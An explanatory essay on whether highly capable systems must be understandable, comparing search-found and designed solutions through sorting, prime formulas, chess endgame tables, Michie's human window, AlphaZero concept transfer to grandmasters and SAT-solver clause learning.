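# Must highly capable systems be understandable? Search-based and compact solutions compared

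## What it means to understand a capable system

Some computer programs solve a problem by a short method that a person worked out. Others are found by search, which generates many candidates and keeps the ones that pass a test. Search here includes both trying every possibility in turn and training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on thousands to billions of numerical weights that an automatic procedure adjusts. A system's capability is how well it performs its task, judged by results alone. A system is understandable if it has an accurate account simple enough for a trained person to follow and use. It is opaque if nobody currently has such an account, whether or not one exists. Computer scientists, mathematicians and AI safety researchers disagree about how capable a system can become while it stays opaque.

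Sorting a list of integers illustrates the problem on a small scale. In *Search versus design* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint imagines someone who needs a sorting program for a setting where a single wrong output would kill many people, and who doesn't know the standard algorithms. That person could write a program from scratch in Python or train a neural network. The conditions for training are nearly ideal, because examples are free and unlimited and the definition of a sorted list is clear. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would be reluctant to use it, because any test set has a longest list and a largest integer, and the results give no assurance about anything beyond them. Even within those limits, the tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. There are 10²⁰ lists of ten integers between 0 and 99, so a billion tests would cover one in a hundred billion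 of them.

Insertion sort, by comparison, is a method a beginner might well write by hand. It takes the items one at a time and slots each into its place among the items already handled. A single item is already in order, and if the first *k* items are in order, the next insertion puts the first *k* + 1 in order, so the whole list ends up sorted. This argument covers lists of every length, including those nobody will ever try. For the network, we have only the record of tests passed. To get anything better, Flint would watch examples pass through the layers, write pseudocode for larger and larger pieces, and finally ask whether the assembled pseudocode sorts.

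A commenter on the essay thought that its argument relied too heavily on the lethal stakes. Given several million tests on the kinds of lists the network would sort in use, this commenter would choose it over a human sorter, and would redesign any system in which one bad sort is fatal. Flint conceded that it was unrealistic to demand perfection of every output, but argued that some properties of an advanced AI system must hold at every step, and that external tests cannot establish that they do. Testing is often enough when the kinds of input stay the same and mistakes do little harm. The case for understanding the system grows stronger as either condition fails.

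### Procedure, solution and reason

When people say they understand a system, they may mean the procedure that found the solution, the solution itself, or the reason the solution works. A formula for prime numbers illustrates the difference. A program can take each whole number *c* from 2 to 100, compute *n*² + *n* + *c* for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and record how long the values stay prime. The longest run of primes comes from *c* = 41. The formula *n*² + *n* + 41 gives a prime for every *n* from 0 to 39 and fails at 40, where the value is 41 × 41.

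A schoolchild can follow the procedure, and the solution fits on half a line. The reason the solution works is much harder to understand. It comes from algebraic number theory and depends on the fact that each number in a certain family built with the square root of −163 factors into primes in only one way. Georg Rabinowitsch proved this connection in 1913. Someone could run the program and use its answer for life without knowing any of this.

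A system can also be impossible to read even though the reason it works is simple. Anyone can explain why a table that pairs each of those 10²⁰ lists with its sorted version works, but no one could read the table. With a trained network, the procedure that finds the weights is usually easier to understand than the weights themselves. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the error, and a student can program it in an afternoon. The claim that nobody understands neural networks is therefore wrong about how people make them, though it may be true of the resulting weights.

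The prime formula is also checkable, meaning that a person or program can verify the claim step by step without understanding why it is true. The claim covers only forty values, the largest of which is 1,601, and dividing each by small primes shows that it is prime. Checking in this sense is stronger than testing because it covers every case in the claim. A million successful sorts don't prove that a program sorts every list correctly.

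A formal proof, which a program can check line by line, closes that gap. Another commenter on Flint's essay observed that code with such a proof is safe to rely on even if nobody understands the code. But somebody first has to write down exactly what counts as success. For sorting, that takes a sentence. The commenter's contrasting example was a neural network that turns pictures of horses into pictures of zebras, where it is hard to see what the formal statement would be. The commenter suspected that this task takes more information about horses and zebras than a person can hold in mind at once. If so, people might understand each small part of a good solution without understanding the whole.

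### Short descriptions and readable ones

A compact solution is one with a short complete description. The standard measure of shortness is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. For example, the 18-character Python program `print("01"*500000)` produces the string 010101… continued to a million characters. The choice of programming language matters little, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another, which adds only a fixed length.

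If a million coin tosses are written as a string of 0s and 1s, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string.

It can be very hard to tell the two kinds of string apart. The first million digits of π look like noise to ordinary statistical tests, yet a program of a few lines prints them. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a billion bits, and that program would be a short description of a string that has no short description. Years of failing to find a compact description of an object are therefore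 weak evidence that none exists.

A compact account can also be hard to understand. Flint observes that many people are comfortable with interlinked database tables, which take a lot of describing, but struggle with rings in abstract algebra, which take only a few lines. People learn new concepts by analogy to old ones. Flint therefore suggests measuring how hard something is to understand by the length of its shortest description in concepts that a particular person already has, without counting the descriptions of those concepts. By that measure, the reason behind *n*² + *n* + 41 is fairly short for a number theorist and very long for almost everyone else. There are obstacles besides length. Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, used the term "human window" for the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out.

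### Design and search

In Flint's theory, hand-made things tend to be easier to understand because engineers alternate between construction and factorization. In construction, the engineer puts existing materials together until something works. In factorization, the engineer rearranges the result into parts that can each be described briefly. A programmer might write one long function, get it working, notice that part of it finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped curve, and move that part into its own function with a one-sentence description. The programmer then only needs to remember the description, not the code. With too little factorization, people can only work with the result by trial and error, while too much too early divides the problem in the wrong places because nobody understands it well yet.

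Flint calls the one-sentence label a "helpful story". The story must be simple, meaning that its form suits human minds, and accurate, meaning that someone who treats the artifact as though it really were that simple is not harmed or surprised. An artifact together with a helpful story is an "abstraction layer". A "comprehensible artifact" is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, joined by only a limited amount of construction.

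That last definition is recursive. A car is comprehensible at each level, from the pedals to the engine to the parts of the engine. A network that labels photographs as cats or dogs has a helpful story, that a picture goes in and a label comes out, and people can build with it. But at the time of the essay nobody could divide such a network into crisp parts with stories of their own, so by Flint's definition it was usable without being comprehensible.

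An account of how a system works can easily be inaccurate. While writing a small program to manage Google Cloud projects, Flint received an error code that by convention means "forbidden", and spent some time trying to fix the log-in. The service was returning that code for projects that did not exist yet. In a more serious example, Mike Wu and colleagues trained networks for medical diagnosis so that small decision trees would approximate them. On one yes-or-no task, the tree and the network agreed in about 85 to 90 per cent of test cases. In the rest the tree gave the opposite answer, and those may well be the cases that a doctor would most want explained. Flint also objected that the training shaped only the network's outputs, so even where the two agree, the tree does not show how the network reached its answer.

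In this scheme, search is construction without factorization. The procedure builds and scores candidates, and legibility has no effect on the score unless somebody adds a term for it. Only a small fraction of valid Python programs would pass review at a software company. Flint presumes that the same is true of networks, and expects that even a training run that started from a well-organized network would drift away from it unless something held it there. MIT Technology Review's *Technology Design or Evolution?* draws much the same contrast but is more critical of design. It credits designed systems with subsystems that people easily understand and reuse, but argues that these systems break easily and, when the article appeared, had solved only simple problems.

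Flint's evidence about design is a diary of work on one script. Over about five hours across three days, a timer rang every ten minutes and Flint wrote down what the work consisted of. It hardly ever felt like searching, and instead felt like following known recipes. As Flint more or less admits, this is one person's introspection about a task with little algorithmic difficulty. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that designers may well search through mental models without being able to notice it. Christiano preferred to distinguish between things that work because of the story and things that work because something evaluated them and kept them, and added that most practical artifacts work for a mixture of both reasons.

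### Evolved bodies and systems that learn

Evolution is a search process, so its products are a good test of the theory. One commenter argued that they count against it because animals have recognizable parts. They have a tube for food with organs attached, bones for structure, muscles that pull on the bones, and most of the control in one place. Told only that animals are machines made of trillions of microscopic machines and that evolution produced them, the commenter would have expected to open one up and recognize nothing. The commenter attributed the difference to evolution repeatedly revising and re-evaluating designs, rather than drawing a single working design at random.

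Biologists can measure modularity. *Evolution of Modularity*, a 2019 post by John Wentworth based on a chapter of Uri Alon's systems biology textbook, describes one method, which is to map the network of proteins, partition it with an algorithm, and compare the connectivity of the parts. Biologists also see modularity in the laboratory, where protein subunits keep their function when fused to other proteins.

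Other readers were less convinced that bodies are legible. One accepted that bodies have distinct organs, but thought that anyone who tries to use this knowledge in medicine or nutrition soon has to return to trial and error. Flint replied that modularity is only part of what comprehension needs, and that the stories also have to come from somewhere; people have studied trees for centuries and are not finished. This seems right, but it weakens his position somewhat, because if search often leaves well-separated parts behind, a later investigator has something to find. The essay suggests a possible reason for such parts, which is that a genome can store only so much information. A limit on description length may push a search towards reusable parts.

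Designed systems are not necessarily understandable either. A commenter imagined sending a pile of smartphones to Isaac Newton, who would have made almost no progress in understanding them. Flint replied that comprehensibility is a property of an artifact together with its documentation, and that Newton could have learned what a modern thirty-year-old learns if someone had also sent the books.

Another objection concerns what a system learns after its design is finished. A commenter on a companion post of Flint's imagined that engineers had built a general AI system, understood every part of it, and then told it to read a book. The system's learning algorithm would find concepts that nobody had put there, and the result would be closer to a product of search than to the thing the engineers designed. The commenter concluded that a system which acquires ideas its makers lack must be at least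 partly a black box. Flint accepted most of this but distinguished the outer architecture, which people might design, from the search for explanations and plans, which the finished system would still carry out. For the larger question, this is probably the most important of the objections, because learning new things is a large part of what makes a system capable. It shows that nobody can write a full account of such a system in advance, though it leaves open whether someone could write one later.

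Researchers could also change what the search looks for. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed making tools for inspecting a finished network part of the training objective, so that legibility would affect the score. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further and holds that most black-box models have an interpretable alternative that is about as accurate.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

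Flint describes search as new to engineering, but a commenter objected that farmers have bred plants and animals for some ten thousand years with very little idea of how either works. The automation is new, however. A search that runs on computers improves as computing gets cheaper, while design, in Flint's words, "remains stuck at the fixed pace of human cognition". Flint proposed automating design as well, but acknowledged that nobody knew how.

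"The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, is the classic statement of how hand-built knowledge loses out as computing gets cheaper. Sutton argues that the same pattern has recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a subject into their programs, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from general methods that can make use of more computation. He says the two methods that scale in this way are search, in the narrower sense of looking through possibilities, and learning. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical models in the 1970s beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks with only a few built-in assumptions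 replaced hand-made detectors for edges and other features.

Sutton's evidence is a set of well-known victories chosen in hindsight, and his thesis has no deadline, which makes it hard to refute. The vision networks also kept some human design. Still, the pattern is real, and AI research since 2019 has mostly followed it. Its implications for understanding are less clear, because the essay compares methods by their results, and a method can get better results whether or not its products have a compact account. Sutton takes a position on that only towards the end, when he calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex and advises researchers to build in only the general methods that can discover such complexity. He asserts this complexity more than he argues for it, but if he is right, people will continue to understand the finding procedure, which is short, and should not expect a short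 account of what it finds.

The dispute is therefore about whether a highly capable system must, in principle, have some accurate account that a trained person could follow, and whether anyone will, in practice, find that account with the resources somebody is willing to spend. A thought experiment of Flint's shows how much the answers could differ. In a world with machine learning but without Newton's mechanics, astronomers train a network on the positions of the planets until its predictions are excellent. A compact account of those motions exists, but the astronomers cannot read it off the weights. They could train the network to print explanations along with its predictions, but without the law of gravity to check them against, they would have to reward the explanations that sounded right to them.

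## Chess: endgame tables, full search and learned judgement

Flint's astronomers could not tell a true explanation from one that only sounded right. Chess endings with only a few pieces are easier to study because a computer can work out and store the correct result of every position, so anyone who proposes a rule for playing the ending can compare it with perfect play. These stored results are also an early example of flawless play that nobody, including the person who computed them, could explain.

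### Building a table backwards from checkmate

An endgame table lists every position that can arise with a given set of pieces and gives a best move for each. *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames* (Niblett, 1982), a thesis that Michie supervised, describes how to build one.

Suppose White is trying to win. The program first gives the label 0 to every position in which Black is to move and is already checkmated. It then gives the label 1 to every position with White to move from which at least one legal move leads to a 0. One such move is enough because White can choose it. Next, the program gives the label 2 to positions with Black to move from which every legal move leads to a position that already has a label. Every move must do so because Black would choose any move that avoided the loss. The program alternates between these two rules, giving each position the first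 label it qualifies for. Since the number of positions is finite, a round eventually adds no labels and the program stops. White cannot force a win from any position that still has no label.

Each label is the number of moves left, counting each side's moves separately, so a 7 means that White mates on its fourth move from there. White moves to the lowest label available, and a losing Black holds out longest by moving to the highest. A capture takes the game into a different ending, so a table for queen against rook also has to start from positions where White has safely taken the rook. Niblett's version allows for this by accepting any set of target positions. It leaves out castling, en passant captures, draws by repetition and the fifty-move rule, so the play is perfect for a slightly simplified version of chess.

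The method for building an endgame table can be proved correct by induction, much like insertion sort. The procedure and the reason its answers are correct are both easy to understand, but the list of answers, which the program uses to choose its moves, is opaque.

The early tables were small. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino trace the idea to a 1970 thesis by Thomas Ströhlein, and report that M. R. B. Clarke published a table of 98,304 entries for king and pawn against king in 1977. That is 64 × 64 × 24, with 64 squares for each king and 24 for the pawn. Only 24 of the pawn's 48 possible squares are needed because the left and right halves of the board are mirror images.

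### The 1977 demonstration in Toronto

In the same year Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed the table for king and queen against king and rook, which had about 4 million entries after he removed symmetrical cases. The side with the queen wins from nearly every starting position, and chess masters could ordinarily count on beating any human defender. At a computing conference in Toronto, the International Masters Lawrence Day and Hans Berliner, the latter a former world correspondence champion, tried many times to demonstrate the win against Thompson's program, which took its defensive moves from the table, but they failed. *(Game-)tree searcher search* reports that the program also frustrated a grandmaster, Walter Browne, in the same ending that year.

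Michie told the Toronto story in a report that van Emden and Vellino quote at length. The two masters wanted to know the main ideas of the defence. They could get no answer from Thompson or the program, because the table paired positions with moves and contained nothing resembling an idea, a theme or a goal. Michie called what was missing a "conceptual interface".

The demonstration shows that nobody in the room knew of any ideas underlying the defence, but it doesn't show that there were none. The masters' own account of the ending had seemed adequate as long as they played against people, presumably because human defenders shared many of the same ideas about where the pieces belong, and so tended to make the moves that the standard technique was good at beating. Niblett's thesis suggests that this was not peculiar to one ending. When he compared human play with complete tables, he found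 that it was almost never optimal even in simple endings, and was often incorrect, meaning that it threw away a win or a draw.

### Four ways to program one ending

Van Emden and Vellino use the queen-and-rook ending to compare four kinds of program. All four play it perfectly and differ only in how much they store and how much they calculate.

A pure table program stores a move for every position and does one look-up per turn. A pure search program stores almost nothing except the rules of chess, and follows every line of play to its end on every turn. Between them are two kinds of program that use rules. One starts from the table. It gathers all the positions that share a best move, uses machine learning to find features that identify them, and replaces the group with a rule to play that move whenever a position has those features. The other starts from search. A chess expert divides the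 ending into stages, each with a goal that makes the rest of the win easier, such as driving the enemy king to the edge. Rules decide which stage the position belongs to, and the program searches only as far as that stage's goal. Michie designed a programming language called Advice Language for this second kind of program.

Dividing the play into stages saves so much work because the number of lines grows exponentially with their length. If each side always has ten legal moves, there are 10²⁰ lines of twenty moves. Four stages of five moves have 100,000 lines each, or 400,000 in total. Van Emden and Vellino say that a program of this sort for queen against rook runs quickly on a cheap laptop.

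| Program | Memory | Processing | Can a person see why a move is good? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure table | Most | Least | No | Yes |
| Rules that choose a move | Less than the table | More than the table | Yes, if the features mean something to a player | Yes |
| Rules that choose a subgame, then a short search | More than full search | Far less than full search | Yes | Yes, if the stages are few |
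| Pure search | Least | Most | Yes | No |

### Michie's human window

The last two columns of the table are Michie's. A person can easily check a pure search program, since it consists of the rules of chess and the principle that whatever helps one player hurts the other. But nobody could play by following it, because working through 10²⁰ lines at one line a second would take about three trillion years, and people can hold only a few moves and replies in short-term memory. Michie described such a program as intelligible to people but not executable by them.

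Thompson's endgame table has 4 million entries. It could be printed as something like a telephone directory, which would fill 10,000 pages at 400 entries a page. Anyone who could find the right line could then play the ending perfectly without knowing why any of the moves was good. Some of the moves would look like mistakes to a strong player.

Michie pictured all the correct programs for a task along a line, with pure search at one end and the pure table at the other. Programs are intelligible up to some distance from the search end and executable up to some distance from the table end, and the human window is where these ranges overlap. Van Emden and Vellino place both kinds of rule-based program there. Michie thought that machine intelligence researchers should find out whether a task has such a window and, if it does, build the program inside it.

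His reason was practical. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens automated a mill that flattened hot steel slabs into thin sheet by passing them through a series of rollers. Each set of rollers had to run faster than the one before, and an error in the speeds could stop the whole line at great expense. The company had good mathematical models of the process and expected a computer to outperform its operators. When the results disappointed, it kept the computer in charge but told the operators to override it if they suspected a malfunction. The operators could not make sense of what the line was doing. At first they were tempted to interfere even when the controller was working as accurately as its designers intended. After they learned not to, they also failed to step in when they were needed.

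Van Emden and Vellino retell this from a 1977 article in *New Scientist* and give no figures for errors or losses, so it is an anecdote about one plant. It doesn't show that a more readable controller would have been as accurate. Unlike the Toronto demonstration, though, it illustrates that an explanation is of no use to a supervisor if the only person who could give it isn't on shift. The controller was based on explicit mathematical models, so its engineers could presumably have explained what it was doing, given time, but the operators couldn't follow it while the steel was moving.

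### Whether every ending has a window

Michie's programme had mixed results on the small endings. Niblett wrote a strategy for king and pawn against king and proved it correct. But he also cites another researcher who reported very great difficulty in writing a correct program for king and rook against a bare king, an ending that beginners learn.

King and rook against king and knight was worse. Ivan Bratko wrote a set of advice rules for the side with the knight, which is trying to draw. Niblett built the complete table, checked the rules against it and found errors. Bratko's second version also had errors. Niblett had expected the ending to be manageable, but correct play turned out to be hard even for chess masters. He concluded that trying to correct the rules produced a system that was hard to modify and "conceptually opaque". So a program made up entirely of rules in chess vocabulary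 can still fall outside the window if it needs too many of them to cover the exceptions.

In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) describe a project for the US Army in which Michie moved on to harder endings. A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied two bishops against a knight. The researchers then tested him against a complete table from Thompson and found that he had mastered part of the ending. Next they chose two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions, and asked thirteen grandmasters to divide one of the longest winning lines into phases of play. The three who replied all asked the researchers not to make their comments public.

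Michie and Hayes-Michie attributed the poor response to awe at the difficulty. But the grandmasters may have had other reasons for not replying, and no one offered them months of study like Roycroft's. The failure to find an account in these cases is weak evidence that none exists. The researchers hoped that machines would find one. Their colleague Stephen Muggleton had written two programs that invented intermediate concepts from raw data, and they expected such programs to teach people endings that nobody could master unaided.

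The project also had trouble validating its tables. The only way Michie and Hayes-Michie knew to validate one was to build another from scratch and compare the two. When they moved their systems between computers, discrepancies appeared that took five months to sort out. In principle, a program can check a table by confirming that each label agrees with the labels of the positions one move away. But the simple proof covers only the method, and a programmer can still make mistakes implementing it.

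### Do limited resources favour meaningful concepts?

Van Emden and Vellino argue that rule-based programs are possible and also that a limited budget favours them, so understandable programs would tend to appear for economic reasons.

Van Emden and Vellino start with a chart of every program that performs the task, with processor cycles on one axis and bytes of memory on the other. They discard any program if another uses less of one resource and no more of the other. The remaining programs form a curve that bends towards the origin, because a program at either extreme can save a lot of one resource by using a little more of the other. A search program can store earlier results, and a table can be compressed, though each further saving uses more of the other resource than the last. Computers of equal price also form curves on the chart, which bend the other way. The cheapest computer that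 can do the job is therefore on the price curve that just touches the program curve, somewhere in the middle, near the rule-based programs. Van Emden and Vellino conclude that "introducing cognitively significant concepts in the KQKR task saves dollars", where KQKR is the ending with king and queen against king and rook.

They admit in a footnote that this requires an idealized market that sells arbitrarily weak computers. At ten bytes an entry, Thompson's table is 40 megabytes, which fits on any phone. The chart also leaves out the work of writing the program. Niblett found it slow and tedious to put chess knowledge into code, while Thompson needed hardly any chess knowledge to compute his table.

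A more serious difficulty is that the argument is not about concepts. The curve bends because programmers can store earlier results and compress data, and neither technique requires knowledge of chess. A compressed table lies in the middle of the chart, just as a set of readable rules does. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect compromises between memory and processing, but not to expect that a person could understand them.

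Full chess is a fairer test, because a complete table of its positions could not be stored. Van Emden and Vellino estimate 10⁵⁰ legal positions at 10 bytes each, or 10⁵¹ bytes in total. That is 10⁴² gigabytes, but they print 10³⁹, which would be correct in terabytes. They also say the table would be about twenty orders of magnitude larger than the largest database of the time. On that figure, the database would have held 10²⁸ bytes, far more than all the storage in the world. Both errors make the table look more feasible than it is. The correct size is several bytes for every atom in the Earth, and the table would still be infeasible if the estimate of positions were a million times too high.

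Their paper is mainly about a different imaginary table, the library in the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, where a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by looking up replies. Van Emden and Vellino count 2⁵⁰⁰ possible fifty-word messages from a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and reduce this to 2⁴⁹⁸ because ordinary text can be compressed by a factor of four. But that compression shortens a 500-bit message to 125 bits, so there are only about 2¹²⁵ plausible messages, or 4 × 10³⁷. No library could hold that many replies either, so their point stands, though by a much smaller margin.

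Full search of chess is as impractical as the full table, because the program would be tiny but would never finish. Every program that plays chess well is therefore some kind of compromise, which is consistent with the argument. Yet Deep Fritz, van Emden and Vellino's example of a strong program, could show a grandmaster a better move but could not explain why it was better. They write that someone would still have to build a version of Deep Fritz inside the human window.

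### Engines that search, and one that doesn't

Since then the strongest engines have become harder to understand. Stockfish looks ahead through moves and replies, skips lines that cannot affect its choice, and scores the positions where it stops. Programmers originally wrote the scoring rules by hand, using features a chess player would recognize, but a small neural network now does much of the scoring. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and combined a large network with a search that concentrates on promising moves. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source version of the same design. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on one computer rating list in April 2026. These ratings use the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means that the stronger side should score about ten points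 for every one it concedes. In both engines a person can follow the search, at least in outline, but the network's weights determine how the position at the end of each line is judged.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, asked how much of the search a network could replace. They took 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The team then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. The largest had 270 million weights. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move and plays the best, without looking at any replies.

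It reached a rating of 2895, grandmaster level, in fast games against humans on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, getting every move in the sequence right. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so it can't have solved most of them from memory.

The 2895 rating needs some qualification. Against other programs, the network was rated 2299. In a tournament among engines, it finished about 410 points below the Stockfish setting used to train it, a gap at which the weaker side should expect roughly 9 per cent of the points. The network receives only the current position as input, so it cannot plan to avoid a draw by repetition. In overwhelmingly won positions, it rated many moves equally good and sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. The researchers dealt with this by using Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored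 above 99 per cent, so the network achieved its 2895 rating with a little help from a search engine.

Networks of this kind improved quickly. Daniel Monroe and the Leela team published *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) at about the same time. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's networks of similar size play better and need less computation. One Leela network recognizes a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can't be dislodged, and finds the only move that draws. The model in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) learned from Stockfish 17 and can suggest a move for any arrangement of pieces, even one unlike anything in normal play.

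Like Thompson's table, a search-free network relies on searching that a computer did beforehand. The table gives exact results for one ending, while the network gives approximate ones for the whole game. The network was trained on about 57 of Stockfish's estimates for every weight, so it has condensed its training data considerably. Van Emden and Vellino left neural networks off their chart because they did not see how to place them. But a network on an ordinary computer uses a definite number of bytes and cycles, like any other program, and this one belongs in the middle of the chart, where they expected meaningful concepts. Nobody programmed concepts into the network, and its playing strength doesn't show which ones, if any, it has.

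Van Emden and Vellino proposed the harder standard of playing chess and also explaining one's moves. Language models are now the obvious candidates, but *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported in April 2026 that none was known to have reached competition level by reasoning in words. The alternative is to take a strong engine that doesn't explain its moves and look inside it for the reasons.

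### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts represented in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people did not already have and tried to teach them to four of the best players in the world.

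When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so a position can have more or less of it. To find a concept, they compare the line of play AlphaZero prefers from a position with worse lines it considered and rejected. They look for directions in which the preferred line scores at least as high as the rejected ones at every step, and choose one that uses few of the numbers. For a concept AlphaZero avoids, they reverse the comparison. They concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because a late improvement in an already superhuman player seemed likely to involve unfamiliar ideas.

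Most of the directions were not useful. To test them, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version less than 20 per cent of the time on positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others, with random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions. A novelty test then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 or 18 in every thousand.

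The researchers tested concepts for novelty by feeding positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if the patterns in AlphaZero's games reproduced it better than those in the human games. In the layer that supplied many of the concepts, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer. The filter is reasonable, but it compares samples of games as AlphaZero's own network represents them, and a grandmaster may know an idea but seldom get the chance to play it.

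All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. First they solved puzzles without help. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without verbal explanations or labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

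| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. Given these rises and falls and a total gain of eleven puzzles, the usual calculation across thirteen concepts cannot give less than about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that. However, the scores came from only four people, so the thirteen results are not really independent, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

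The most important gap is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the test on the weaker AlphaZero included a control trained on random positions. Studying any set of strange and brilliant AlphaZero moves for an hour might have taught the grandmasters to look for such moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level routinely look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but a second group studying unrelated AlphaZero positions would have settled the question.

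In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a good central square. AlphaZero first moves it two squares further, to g5, where a black pawn can attack it from h6, and then retreats to e3. White loses nothing by the detour if Black replies by advancing the pawn, and the advanced pawn weakens the shelter of Black's king. Several moves later White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and has the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The player who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

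The experiment is decent evidence that very strong players can learn some things from AlphaZero they were not already doing. Three of the four grandmasters solved some puzzles unaided, so the ideas were not wholly out of reach to begin with. At the end, the four together still missed more than half of the puzzles. The study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's strength consists of ideas like these. The researchers discarded 97.6 per cent of the concepts because these failed a test on a neural network, so that figure doesn't measure how many concepts people might be unable to learn. Nobody measured whether the grandmasters played better games afterwards.

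It is also hard to say exactly what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as tactics that exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but warn that this may not capture it. They concede that the common element in two of the concept's puzzles is not obvious. To describe it better, they calculated how it relates to named concepts, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. A player with only that description would be unlikely to find the bishop move. The grandmasters improved by studying examples, which is also how people learn much of their chess, and they may have picked up a skill that neither they nor the researchers could yet put into words.

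## SAT solvers: a simple method and a 200-terabyte proof

AlphaZero judges a position using the weights of a neural network, and nobody can prove its judgement right by reading them. SAT solvers are search programs that also get results no person could, but they can support each answer with evidence that another program checks line by line. Their method is simple enough to explain in full, but the evidence is harder to understand, and in the best-known case it filled almost 200 terabytes.

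The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, such as "*a* or not *b*", and a clause holds if at least one of its items is true. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of values makes every clause hold, and unsatisfiable otherwise. Trying every choice soon becomes infeasible, since a formula with 300 variables has more possible choices than the observable universe has atoms.

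Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, according to an editor's letter in Communications of the ACM (2014). This means that if a problem's proposed solutions are short and quick to check, as with timetabling or Sudoku, a computer can quickly translate the problem into SAT. A method that was fast on every SAT formula would therefore be fast on all those problems too. Computer scientists know of no such method, and most doubt that one exists.

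### Clause learning on six clauses

Most of the best solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. A small formula is enough to show how it works:

1. *a* or *b*
2. not *a* or *b*
3. *a* or not *b*
4. not *a* or *c*
5. not *b* or not *c*
6. *c* or *d*

The first five clauses come from an example in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016). The sixth is there so that the solver can take unnecessary steps.

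No clause forces a value yet, so the solver has to guess. Suppose it makes *d* true. Clause 6 now holds, but this forces no other values, so the solver guesses again and makes *a* false.

Since *a* is false, only *b* can make clause 1 true, so the solver **propagates** by setting *b* to true. Solvers spend much of their time on forced assignments like this one.

**Meet a conflict.** Clause 3 needs *a* to be true or *b* to be false, and neither is the case.

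**Learn a clause.** The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. Clause 1 forced *b* to be true, and clause 3 then failed. Clause 1 requires *a* to be true if *b* is false, and clause 3 requires it if *b* is true, so *a* must be true either way. The solver adds this conclusion to the formula as clause 7, "*a*".

**Jump back.** The solver undoes both guesses, because the guess about *d* had nothing to do with the conflict and clause 7 holds regardless of the guesses. A simpler program would have changed only the latest guess and kept *d* true. After failing again, it would have tried *a* and *b* again with *d* false.

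The solver propagates again. Clause 7 makes *a* true. Clause 2 then makes *b* true, clause 4 makes *c* true, and clause 5 fails. This time the solver has no guess to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

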